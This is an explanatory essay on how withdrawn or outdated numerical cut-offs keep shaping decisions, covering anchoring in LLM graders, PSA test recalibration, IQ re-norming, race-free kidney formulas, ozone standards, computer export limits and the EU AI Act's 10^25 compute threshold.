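Kapetanovic and colleagues asked the grader to reason step by step and, separately, warned it to disregard the extra information. Neither instruction reduced the overall effect, although the researchers tested this kind of numerical grading on only one combination of model and task. The warning helped somewhat in a second experiment, in which models sorted industry data into categories and the prompt gave an earlier label. Without a warning, earlier labels blocked 48% of error corrections and turned about 10% of correct judgements into wrong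 ones. The paper also cites Lou and Sun, who found that similar instructions did not fully remove anchoring when GPT-4 and Gemini estimated quantities.

The graders may not have been anchoring on the number itself. Every earlier score was below the acceptance mark, so the prompt implied that the text had already failed. In selected cases that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined in more detail, adding the block of information changed the scores markedly, but changing the number within it made comparatively little difference. A human examiner who heard that a candidate had failed before might similarly become stricter without being drawn to any particular mark.

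No one told the graders that the earlier score was random or came from a faulty test. The experiment shows what happens when an irrelevant score looks genuine, which differs from a formal replacement. All eight models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may respond differently.

Graders are sensitive to other details of a prompt too. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), scores shifted when the researchers changed the reference answer, the score labels or the order of the marking guide. Some of the effect of an old score may therefore come from this more general sensitivity. Unlike a human board, developers can delete the old score from the prompt before the grader sees it.

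### From individuals to committees

No published experiment seems to have retired a threshold and then measured people's decisions under its replacement. Whether the evidence above applies to real committees is therefore a matter of judgement, with arguments on both sides.

Committees have more time than students answering a quiz. The extra time should help if it lets members collect their own evidence, but the experiments with prizes suggest that trying harder does little by itself. Committees also keep records, which can include the board's reasons for withdrawing the old mark but also show that mark to every new member.

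Opponents may be the most useful protection, because they can propose a different number. Wilson and colleagues found no anchoring on the questions that followed their main one, and they suggest that a second number may dilute the effect of the first. For the crane board, an opponent whose calculation gives 76.8 should be more effective than one who only complains that 70 is out of date. Whether discussion helps by itself is less clear. In some experiments with mock juries, deliberation made people better at ignoring forbidden evidence, and in others it made them worse.

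Some influence from an old number is desirable. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that earlier scores can help human raters when their ratings are noisy. The same could be true of a board whose experts disagree widely about the right mark, since the old mark contains information about how past candidates performed. A careful board would convert the old mark to the new scale rather than let the unconverted figure sway its experts to an unknown degree.

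A fairly simple experiment could measure how much a withdrawn mark still influences panels. A testing body would randomly assign several panels to three groups and ask each panel to set a mark on the corrected crane test. The first group would not hear about the old mark. The second would learn that it was 70 and that the board had withdrawn it because of a faulty key. The third would also see the converted figure of 76.8. If the second group chose lower marks than the first, the withdrawn number would still be influencing them, and lock-in could not be the reason, because the panels would have no contracts to rewrite. The third group would show whether seeing the converted figure weakens the effect. A real board could run a small version the next time it revises a mark, by withholding the old figure from half of its panel members until they have written down their own.

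## Replaced measures in medicine, schooling and regulation

Experiments can show that people are influenced by a number even after it is withdrawn, but they can't show what institutions do when they replace a measure. Five such replacements are well documented: a cancer test, an IQ test, a formula for kidney function, the American ozone standard and the limits on exporting fast computers. All five changes were announced, but the institutions differed widely in how they treated their old cut-offs.

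### A cancer test that began to give lower readings

Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein that doctors measure in the blood to help decide which men need a biopsy for prostate cancer. The traditional cut-off is 4 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL). According to *Interassay Variability and Clinical Implications of Five Different Prostate-specific Antigen Assays*, this figure comes from a 1986 study by Hybritech, the first company to make the test. Other manufacturers' tests gave different readings for the same blood, so the World Health Organization (WHO) endorsed a common reference material, and manufacturers began to calibrate their tests to it.

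Blood that reads 4.0 on the Hybritech calibration reads lower on the WHO one. Medical Algorithms' *Conversion between Hybritech and WHO Values for Prostate Specific Antigen (PSA)* gives this formula:

WHO reading = 0.7782 × Hybritech reading + 0.00909

The old cut-off of 4.0 is therefore equivalent to about 3.1 on the WHO calibration. A WHO reading of 4.0 corresponds to about 5.1 on the old calibration, so a clinic that keeps 4.0 after the change has raised its real cut-off by more than a quarter, perhaps without knowing it.

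Jansen, Roobol-Bouts and colleagues (2008), in *Clinical impact of new prostate-specific antigen WHO standardization on biopsy rates*, tested 106 blood samples with both calibrations and found that the WHO readings were 20.3% lower. They then recalculated the readings of 5,865 men to see how many would still have qualified for a biopsy under an unchanged cut-off.

| Cut-off kept (ng/mL) | Fall in biopsies | Fall in cancers detected | Fall in cancers detected if an abnormal examination or ultrasound also leads to a biopsy |
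|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 20% | 19% | 9% |
| 4.0 | 19% | 20% | 11% |

Detected cancers fell about as much as biopsies did, so the men who dropped below the cut-off must have had cancer about as often as the men who stayed above it. Carrying over the cut-off therefore left cancers undetected as well as sparing healthy men needless biopsies. Doctors who also acted on an examination or a scan would miss about half as many of these cancers, as the last column shows.

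Other estimates vary more widely. Stephan, Bangma and colleagues (2009), in *20-25% lower concentrations of total and free prostate-specific antigen (PSA) after calibration*, compared the calibrations in 1,098 patients at four centres and concluded that the old cut-offs could miss up to a third of cancers. Fillée, in *Prostate cancer screening*, simulated the change in calibration for 4,548 referred patients and estimated that the old cut-offs could miss 15%. The estimates should differ somewhat, because the result depends on how many patients have readings just above the cut-off.

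Doctors sometimes look at the percentage of PSA that is free, meaning not bound to other proteins in the blood. Stephan and colleagues also found that this percentage needed no conversion, because free and total PSA both read 20 to 25% lower on the new calibration and the ratio between them did not change significantly. A cut-off on a ratio can stay valid after a recalibration that would make a cut-off on either of its parts inaccurate.

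The effect looks much smaller as a share of all the men screened. *Know Your Test*, a page on a urologist's own website, reports that 2% of 2,304 men screened in Houston fell below 4.0 on WHO-aligned kits but not on Hybritech ones. The page estimates that 7.5 million American men a year have their blood tested on WHO-aligned kits. At the Houston rate, 150,000 of them would be affected, and biopsies would have found about 40,500 cancers. This assumes that the Houston men were typical and that every doctor applies 4.0 mechanically.

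Not every missed cancer causes harm, and the old cut-off never separated healthy men from sick ones. *The complexity of PSA interpretation in clinical practice* reports cancer in about 10% of screened men over 55 whose readings were only 0.6 to 1.0. It also describes two large screening trials, one of which found 21% fewer deaths from prostate cancer while the other found no benefit. Someone who thinks doctors do too many biopsies might welcome a higher cut-off, but they would need to argue for it, because nobody chose 5.1 by weighing the evidence.

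The simulations show what would happen if doctors kept using the old cut-off, but they don't measure how many did. *The complexity of PSA interpretation in clinical practice* gives the conventional cut-off as 4 on the Hybritech calibration and 3.0 or 3.1 on the WHO one, so doctors could have looked up a converted figure. But *Interassay Variability and Clinical Implications of Five Different Prostate-specific Antigen Assays* asserts that doctors often ignore the separate cut-offs that manufacturers recommend. According to *The evolving role of PSA in prostate cancer screening*, recent screening pilots all used a cut-off of 3 without allowing for differences between tests. Since 3 is close to the converted 3.1, pilots that used WHO-calibrated tests may have been applying roughly the old standard, intentionally or not.

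### A fixed line on a test that publishers keep resetting

IQ scores have no natural unit. A publisher gives its test to a sample of the population, sets the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and scores everyone else against that sample. American schools have often required a score of 70 or less for a diagnosis of intellectual disability, formerly called mental retardation. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of people score that low.

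Over the twentieth century people got better at IQ tests, a trend known as the Flynn effect. In the United States the gain is about 0.31 points a year. Scores on a test therefore rise until the publisher re-norms it by testing a new sample and resetting the average to 100. The WISC-R, a widely used children's test, had norms from 1972. By the time its successor, the WISC-III, came out in 1991, the average child would have scored about 106 on the old norms. If children at every level had gained equally, only about 0.8% would have scored 70 or less. The new edition would have brought the share back to 2.3%, nearly three times as many children, although their abilities had not changed.

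So the IQ test is a weakened measure between editions and becomes a replaced measure with each new edition. Because the line stays fixed at 70, the number of children who qualify falls slowly for years, then jumps when a new edition is introduced.

In a 2003 study, Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci looked for that jump in the records of nearly 9,000 children aged 6 to 17. The records came from nine American school systems between 1989 and 1995, while schools were changing editions. Federal law requires schools to retest children in special education, so some children took the old edition twice and others moved to the new one. Children near the cut-off who moved lost about five points and were more likely to receive the diagnosis than similar children who took the same edition both times.

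This is good evidence of cause and effect. Children with unusually low scores tend to score differently the next time anyway, but that applies to both groups. Which edition a child took probably depended more on when the school bought the new test than on the child. The main doubt is whether schools that bought it early differed in other ways.

National figures fit the same account. The number of pupils receiving services for this diagnosis fell steeply for twelve years, then began to rise shortly after the WISC-III appeared. These figures are weaker evidence, however, because the totals were also influenced by pressure on schools to place fewer children from minorities in such programmes.

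Whether schools were right to keep the cut-off at 70 depends on what it should mark, which is not a statistical question. If it should mark the lowest 2.3% of today's children, 70 is correct on every new edition, and the error was letting the norms get old. If it should mark a level of ability below which a child needs help, the equivalent cut-off on the WISC-III was about 65, and keeping 70 extended the diagnosis to more capable children.

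Some psychologists prefer to correct the individual's score. A person who scored 73 in 1992 on norms from 1972 would lose 0.3 points for each of the twenty years, which gives 67 and puts them below the threshold. The correction makes the result depend much less on when the person was tested. But it applies an average trend to one person, and the trend may not be the same at every level of ability. The trend may also not last, since scores in recent European birth cohorts seem to be falling. If that continues, an ageing test will give scores that are too low.

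### Waiting times set by a withdrawn formula

The threshold can also stay the same because the new measure better identifies the level it was meant to mark. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. For decades the usual formulas also included a term for race, which gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same age, sex and creatinine level.

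The race term mattered for transplants because patients who are not yet on dialysis start accumulating waiting time only when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 millilitres per minute. A hypothetical Black patient might have an estimate of 22 with the race term and 19 without it. Under the old formula, which included the term, this patient's kidneys would have to get worse before the waiting time began.

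National guidelines dropped the race term in 2021. From 27 July 2022, the American Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) banned formulas that included it. The network kept the cut-off at 20 without converting it. Conversion would have defeated the purpose of removing the race term, because giving the patient in the example the same result as before would have required a cut-off of about 17 for Black patients and 20 for everyone else.

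The ban did not help patients already on the list, because their waiting times still ran from dates set by the old formula. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* reports that the network's board therefore voted in December 2022 to correct those dates. From 5 January 2023, every kidney programme had a year to review its list. To correct a patient's date, the programme had to document an estimate above 20 with the race term that would have been 20 or lower without it (SRTR, 2024). The network then counted the patient's waiting time from the date of that estimate. Patients did not have to apply for the correction.

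About 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the following year, according to CU Anschutz. A larger study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026, covered 181,314 candidates, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). BlackDoctor.pro's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates* reports that 21,119 of them gained a median of 1.7 years. The researchers used an interrupted time series, meaning they extended the trend from before the policy and checked whether later figures departed from it. Black candidates received 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings than the earlier trend predicted, according to Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*.

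Kidneys from dead donors are scarce, so moving some patients up the waiting list could have pushed others back. The study found no significant change in these transplants for candidates who were not Black, according to ConsultantLive's *Rewriting Race-Based eGFR Equation Changed Kidney Transplant Access*, which also mentions a small general rise over the period.

The data began in January 2022, so there was only a year of earlier figures, and the ban on the old formula came in the middle of that year. Some of the increase may be due to the ban. Even so, this is the best evidence in the five cases that a measure can affect people after its withdrawal. For more than five months, no programme could use the old formula on a new patient, but the dates it had produced still affected who received the next kidney.

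### Duties that outlived an ozone standard

The transplant network treated the results of its old measure as a mistake to undo. American air-quality law, by contrast, keeps many of the duties from an old standard in force after the standard itself no longer applies.

Ground-level ozone is a main component of smog and damages the lungs. The D.C. Circuit's *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) describes the history of the standard. By 1990 the limit was 0.12 parts per million (ppm), averaged over one hour. Congress divided the areas that exceeded it into five classes, from Marginal to Extreme, and gave the dirtier areas more time to comply but stricter duties. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that long exposure did more harm than short peaks and adopted a new limit of 0.08 ppm, averaged over eight hours. The agency had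 calculated that 0.09 ppm on the new measure would give about the same protection as the old limit, so it knowingly chose a stricter one.

The agency also had to translate the boundaries between the classes, and it kept each one the same percentage above the limit. The Moderate class had started 15% above the old limit, at 0.138 ppm, and now started 15% above the new one, at 0.092 ppm. An industry group objected that eight-hour ozone was harder to reduce, citing data in which it had fallen only half as fast as one-hour ozone over twenty years. The agency replied that earlier programmes had not been designed to reduce eight-hour levels and that the ratio between the two measures was becoming constant, and the court accepted the translation.

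The court rejected the agency's use of the old limit to sort areas. Of 122 areas that failed the new standard, the agency planned to put 76 under a more flexible set of rules because they met the old one-hour limit. The court ruled that Congress's stricter rules covered every area above 0.09 ppm on the new measure, the level equivalent to the old limit. The agency had some discretion over areas between 0.08 and 0.09 ppm, because the standard had become tighter there, but a change in measuring technique alone could not release an area from the stricter rules.

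The longest dispute was over whether areas had to keep meeting their existing duties. Air had improved since 1990, so many areas fell into a lower class under the new standard. Baton Rouge had missed its 1999 deadline by 0.002 ppm and was reclassified as Severe, but its eight-hour readings made it only Marginal. A local business group argued that the city should no longer have to introduce the Severe controls. The court disagreed, because the tighter standard would then have weakened regulation in the city.

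The Clean Air Act forbids such "backsliding" when the agency relaxes a standard. The agency had reasoned that the same must apply when it tightens one, but it still wanted to drop several duties. The court made it keep four of them:

- permit rules for new and expanded factories
- fees for large polluters in the worst areas if those areas miss their deadline
- emergency measures that start when an area falls behind
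- limits on vehicle emissions in transport plans

Under this ruling, an area could still have to take emergency measures for exceeding 0.12 ppm, although that standard no longer existed.

The court's reasoning about the fees gives a new argument for keeping a legacy cut-off, one that doesn't depend on habit or the cost of rewriting contracts. No fees were due until 2005, and the agency withdrew the standard just before then. If that cancelled the fees, the court observed, the agency could change the standard every fourteenth year and no polluter would ever pay. Replacing a measure would then let people escape obligations they had failed to meet.

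Keeping old requirements also has drawbacks. The agency complained that checking transport plans against two standards would be burdensome and confusing. It had also found that the new standard generally limited short peaks better than the old one. But the court was interpreting a statute, so it did not have to decide whether the old duties still justified the burden. The D.C. Circuit (2007) declined to rehear the case.

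A second South Coast ruling followed in 2018. The agency had lowered the eight-hour limit from 84 to 75 parts per billion in 2008, without changing the measure, and revoked the older limit in 2015. The court again agreed that the agency could revoke a standard if it kept adequate protections against backsliding, according to ELR's *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. EPA* (2018). But it struck down nine parts of the agency's rule, according to Power Magazine. Justia's *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. EPA* (2018) lists among these the waiver of the old deadlines and the removal of permit rules from "orphan" areas, which were officially failing the 1997 limit but not the 2008 one.

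In Houston, some duties under the one-hour standard lasted about fifteen years after EPA revoked it. When EPA (2020) ended them, it also approved a plan for the area to keep meeting the revoked limits until 2032. None of these documents measures how much keeping the old duties improved air quality.

### A new yardstick for fast computers

Export controls on computers are the closest of the five cases to the compute thresholds in AI law, although they limit a machine's speed rather than training compute. The United States requires a licence to export powerful computers to certain countries. For more than a decade it measured their power by "composite theoretical performance" (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

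As ordinary computers improved, officials kept raising the limit. The main national-security limit rose from 260 MTOPS to 2,000 in 1998 and had reached 190,000 by 2006. In October 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* also raised the exemptions from licensing to 28,000 or 45,000 MTOPS, depending on the destination. Officials kept making changes even though a 1997 law required the President to report to Congress 60 days before changing the level for some countries.

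Raising the threshold could not correct flaws in the measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that CTP counted simple operations that cheap chips had come to perform in large numbers for multimedia, which overstated the chips' scientific performance by up to a factor of two. Clusters of ordinary chips therefore looked as powerful as vector supercomputers, specialised machines that matter more for national security. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to replace CTP with "adjusted peak performance" (APP).

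APP counts only high-precision calculations, in trillions per second, and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The result is measured in weighted teraflops (WT). The new main limit was 0.75 WT, which a vector machine reaches at about 0.83 trillion calculations per second and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion.

American officials chose the new limit of 0.75 without converting the old limit of 190,000. They studied benchmark tests, the machines that the defence and energy departments bought, and what other countries could already build. Chinese clusters of ordinary chips, for example, were on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. Every machine within the old limit was also within the new one, and some machines above the old limit no longer needed a licence. The Bureau expected about 90% fewer licence applications over the next six months, a drop of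 six applications.

The Bureau did convert the old numbers for many lesser limits, which existed only in American rules. Officials looked for a chip with a CTP close to the old limit, calculated its APP, and rounded up. The lowest limit was 6 MTOPS, about the performance of a 1980s Intel 386 chip, and it became 0.00001 WT. The last column below shows each new limit divided by the old one.

| Old limit (MTOPS) | New limit (WT) | WT per million MTOPS |
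|---|---|---|
| 190,000 (main limit, chosen afresh) | 0.75 | 3.9 |
| 28,000 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 12,000 | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| 6,500 | 0.0015 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.00001 | 1.7 |

After conversion, the limit of 28,000 became a lower number than the limit of 12,000. The Bureau does not explain the reversal, but it may come from the choice of chip. Two chips with the same CTP can have different APPs, so the result depends on which chip an official picks. This mismatch was part of the reason for changing the measure. Rounding probably accounts for the high ratio in the bottom row. As with the crane board's practical test, the converted number is reliable only to the extent that the two measures match.

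In the same rule, the Bureau removed an obsolete exemption for computers of 500 MTOPS or less. Officials had to notify Congress before licensing certain exports to countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism, but the exemption waived this requirement for computers that slow. Once the main limit rose to 2,000 MTOPS in 1998, the controls in question no longer applied to such computers, so the exemption covered nothing. It stayed in the regulations for another eight years because, as the Bureau admitted, officials repeatedly overlooked it.

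The 2006 change ended the old main limit, but rules for microprocessors went on using CTP, the old measure, until the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the last references in a later rule. The new measure's limit also needed revision, and the Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised it.

### The five responses compared

| Case | Treatment of the old cut-off | Who changed the measure | Who applied the cut-off | Evidence of an effect |
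|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | Conversion available, carry-over likely in some clinics | Manufacturers | Doctors | Simulations with real patients' readings |
| IQ | 70 kept through each re-norming | Test publishers | Schools | Comparison of retested children |
| Kidney function | 20 kept, past dates corrected | Guideline writers and the transplant network | Transplant programmes, under the network's rules | Transplant rates before and after |
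| Ozone | Classes converted, old duties retained | EPA | EPA and the states | None measured |
| Computers | Main limit chosen afresh, many others converted | Wassenaar states | US government | Forecast only |

Unplanned effects seem most likely where one group changes the measure and another applies the cut-off. Manufacturers recalibrated the PSA test, but thousands of doctors had memorized 4.0 as the cut-off. Test publishers re-normed the IQ test but had no power over the cut-off of 70 that schools used. In the ozone and computer cases, the officials who changed the measure were also responsible for the limits and worked out new ones at the same time. This pattern fits the expectation that a cut-off is hardest to change when it is in rules that the body changing the measure does not control, though five cases that researchers and courts happened to record can't establish a general rule.

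The cases also suggest that no single response is right for every replacement. The transplant network had a good reason to keep 20, because it wanted a particular level of kidney function and the new formula identified that level more fairly. The evidence for the PSA threshold of 4.0 came from studies that used the Hybritech calibration, so a doctor who wants to rely on those studies needs the converted figure. The ozone duties raise a separate question of fairness, because some areas would have gained from the change by having missed their deadlines.

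Only three of the cases support claims about cause and effect, and each supports a different claim. The PSA studies show what an unchanged cut-off does to a given group of men, because the researchers compared both calibrations on the same blood, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci found an effect on real diagnoses, though there was a defensible reason to keep the cut-off they studied fixed. The transplant study estimates the benefit of correcting old classifications, which is indirect evidence of the harm those classifications did. The ozone rulings and the export rules are reliable records of what institutions did and why, but they include no comparison with what would have happened under another response.

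None of the five separates the old number's influence on people's judgement from other causes. Doctors who kept the 4.0 cut-off may have been anchored to it, may not have heard about the new calibration, or may have thought a higher cut-off was sensible. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to ask laboratories and doctors when they learned of the change and what they did next.

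Correcting old results also depends on what records people have kept. Transplant programmes could recalculate old estimates because they still had the patients' test results. A clinic that recorded only "PSA normal" could not do the same, and even a recorded reading is hard to convert if nobody knows which calibration produced it. Stephan and colleagues therefore recommend that laboratories name the manufacturer and calibration on every PSA report.

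## The European Union's 10^25 compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act still uses the compute threshold of 10^25 operations that its drafters chose in 2023. American export officials, by contrast, replaced their measure of computing power and set new limits to go with it. Nobody has announced a replacement for the EU threshold, so it is a weakened measure rather than a replaced one. The case is unusual because the law requires the responsible body to keep the number up to date.

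### What Article 51 does

The Act places some duties on every company that provides a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. It adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's guidelines, as published by PPC Land (2025), describe these risks as specific to the most advanced models and able to affect the EU market significantly. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

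The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, gives two routes into this class. A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

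Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider can contest this presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model does not present a systemic risk. A model above the threshold can therefore avoid the classification, and the Commission can apply it to a model below the threshold. Under similar rules, the crane board could license a candidate who scored 69 but proved their skill on a real crane, and refuse a candidate who scored 90 but had dropped a load.

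Under paragraph 3 of the article, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" so that they reflect the state of the art. It doesn't need a new law to do this. It uses a delegated act, which changes details of an existing law unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

The paragraph gives two examples of developments that might call for a change, but it does not specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute, while more efficient hardware lets them afford larger training runs, which is a reason to raise it.

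### Counting a model's compute

The most detailed study of the threshold is *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025). They wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, and it does not represent the Commission's views. One of them, Lennart Heim, had defended compute thresholds in a 2024 paper with Koessler, so the two works are not independent.

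Their simplest formula for compute is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the computer runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

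Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens of text. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. It leaves out the extra computation that long texts need, and Meta used very long texts for about 5% of the training. A detailed calculation that includes this computation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% higher.

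A regulator can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the training time and the share of top speed achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, near the middle of the usual range, the chips would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

In a comparison of 23 estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. For a model near the threshold, one method could therefore give 0.8 × 10^25 and the other 1.12 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would take the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which is 0.95 × 10^25, just below the threshold.

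Deciding what to count can make a much larger difference. An explanatory recital in the Act covers computation meant to improve a model before its release, such as generating synthetic data (training material produced by other models). Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly updates the final model or depends on its current state. They would exclude the computation used to generate synthetic data that any developer could reuse, although they acknowledge that the recital supports counting it.

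AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows how much this choice can matter. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so a count that included only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. If developers came to train general-purpose models this way, a new counting rule could change a model's total several hundredfold. That would effectively replace the measure, even if Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25.

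### Why the measure has weakened

Larger training runs still tend to produce better models. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which those with larger training runs were clearly better at predicting text. But compute is only weakly related to average performance across many tasks, and it does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

Better training methods are part of the reason. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning. Researchers later raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68% by adding about 2% to its training compute. This example probably exaggerates the improvement, because small models that do well on one test seem to lack larger models' ability to reason across subjects.

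Developers have also found ways to get more from post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Erben and colleagues estimate that one common form used about 1% as much compute as the main run for Llama 3.1 405B. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of its compute for the model R1 on post-training, and the model's reasoning improved much more than that share would suggest. Erben and colleagues caution that R1 is a single case.

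Some post-training uses so little compute that it hardly affects the count. In one stage of its post-training, Tülu 405B learned from pairs of better and worse answers. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly one part in 80,000 of the model's total, and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain was small, but similar techniques can greatly strengthen a particular skill, possibly one that worries a regulator.

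The third change is that models now do more computation when people use them. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which can improve their answers. This computation doesn't count as training compute, so two models with the same training compute can perform very differently.

The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) argues that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. It also objects that they depart from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technique over another. Erben and colleagues, however, consider compute the best measure available before a model's release, and note that developers have generally used efficiency gains to build larger models rather than to spend less. They think compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept the same base models and improved them through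 post-training with little additional compute, but they saw no sign of this in 2025.

### How far the line has drifted

The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If it grows 4.5-fold a year, a threshold that starts level with the largest training runs is soon far below them:

| Years since the line was set | Largest run ÷ threshold | Largest run, if it began at 10^25 |
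|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 91 | 9.1 × 10^26 |

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a run that starts at the threshold is followed three years later by one 64 times above it. At fivefold growth, the multiple is 125. Real growth is less regular, and the largest run of 2023 was not exactly at the threshold. Still, the multiples after two years, 16 and 25, are consistent with the estimate that the largest runs passed 10^26 in 2025. The disagreement between the two counting methods is small compared with a gap of this size.

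Whether the threshold should rise 91-fold depends on which models a regulator wants to catch. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model as capable as one trained with 10^25 operations at the start would need only 1/27 as much compute, or about 3.7 × 10^23 operations. The regulator would have to lower the threshold to that figure to keep catching models with that capability, but raise it to 9.1 × 10^26, about 2,500 times the lower figure, to keep catching only the largest models.

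Schools faced the same choice between a relative line and a fixed level with the IQ cut-off of 70. The AI Act's wording favours the relative reading, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The argument for a fixed level is that a model able to help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a rival's model overtakes it. But it may become less dangerous if people improve their defences in the meantime, which is why Erben and colleagues list society's adaptation among the reasons for raising a threshold.

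### Which models the line should catch

Erben and colleagues prefer the relative reading, largely because a regulator can examine only a limited number of models. They would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced ones. They also forecast how many models would have passed 10^25 by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across those dates, their estimates range from 25 to 2,007 models. Such a wide range is little help in deciding how many staff to hire, but even the lowest estimate exceeds the 10 to 20 models they want the threshold to identify.

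They therefore recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, which also appears in American law. The change would affect only models between the two thresholds, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which at 3.8 × 10^25 would no longer be above the line.

A single increase in the threshold would soon be out of date, because compute that grows 4.5-fold a year grows tenfold in about 18 months. Erben and colleagues discuss three ways to adjust the threshold repeatedly.

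One option is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and a model trained with 8 × 10^25 would be above it. If another company then completed a run of 10^27, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and the model would fall below it, although its developer had changed nothing. The threshold would rise automatically as training runs grew, but developers would find it hard to plan, and a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose a large run. It would also not account for better algorithms.

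Another option is to review the threshold on fixed dates, once or twice a year. Reviewers could consult industry and weigh the evidence. If reviews were six months apart, they would have to allow for compute roughly doubling in between. But developers could time their projects around the reviews, and a breakthrough might come just after one.

The third is to let a standing expert body change the threshold at any time, based on the evidence. Such a body could respond quickly and build up knowledge, but it would need enough qualified staff, and developers might face unexpected duties. The study's summary recommends reviews twice a year, while its main text leans towards a standing body, which could also hold regular reviews.

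Erben and colleagues regard lowering the threshold as a last resort, because a lower one could cover many legacy systems. In the example above, a threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 would cover a three-year-old model trained with 10^24 operations, while a new model could match its capability with about 3.7 × 10^22 operations and stay well below the threshold. Because newer models need less compute to reach the same capability, a regulator who lowered the threshold might have to exempt models developed before a certain date. This form of grandfathering would complicate the rules further.

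### Attempts to change it

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A few days earlier, journalist Luca Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and adding a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Act already gave providers a right to contest the presumption, so the experts presumably wanted a more workable procedure.

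The Commission planned to tell member states how it intended to update the threshold at a meeting on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules, since it could change the number by itself. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026, and that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. That would put the total much nearer the bottom of the JRC study's range than the top.

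Lawmakers then amended the AI Act without changing the threshold. The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, skip Articles 51 to 55. The official consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the day the regulation took effect, still sets the threshold at 10^25. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* confirms that the duties for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, kept their original timetable.

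The regulation did not address Article 51, but this is only weak evidence that lawmakers approved of the threshold. The Commission had wanted to keep the threshold separate from the simplification effort, which included the regulation, so the omission was likely whether or not lawmakers approved. The threshold soon mattered more, because on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

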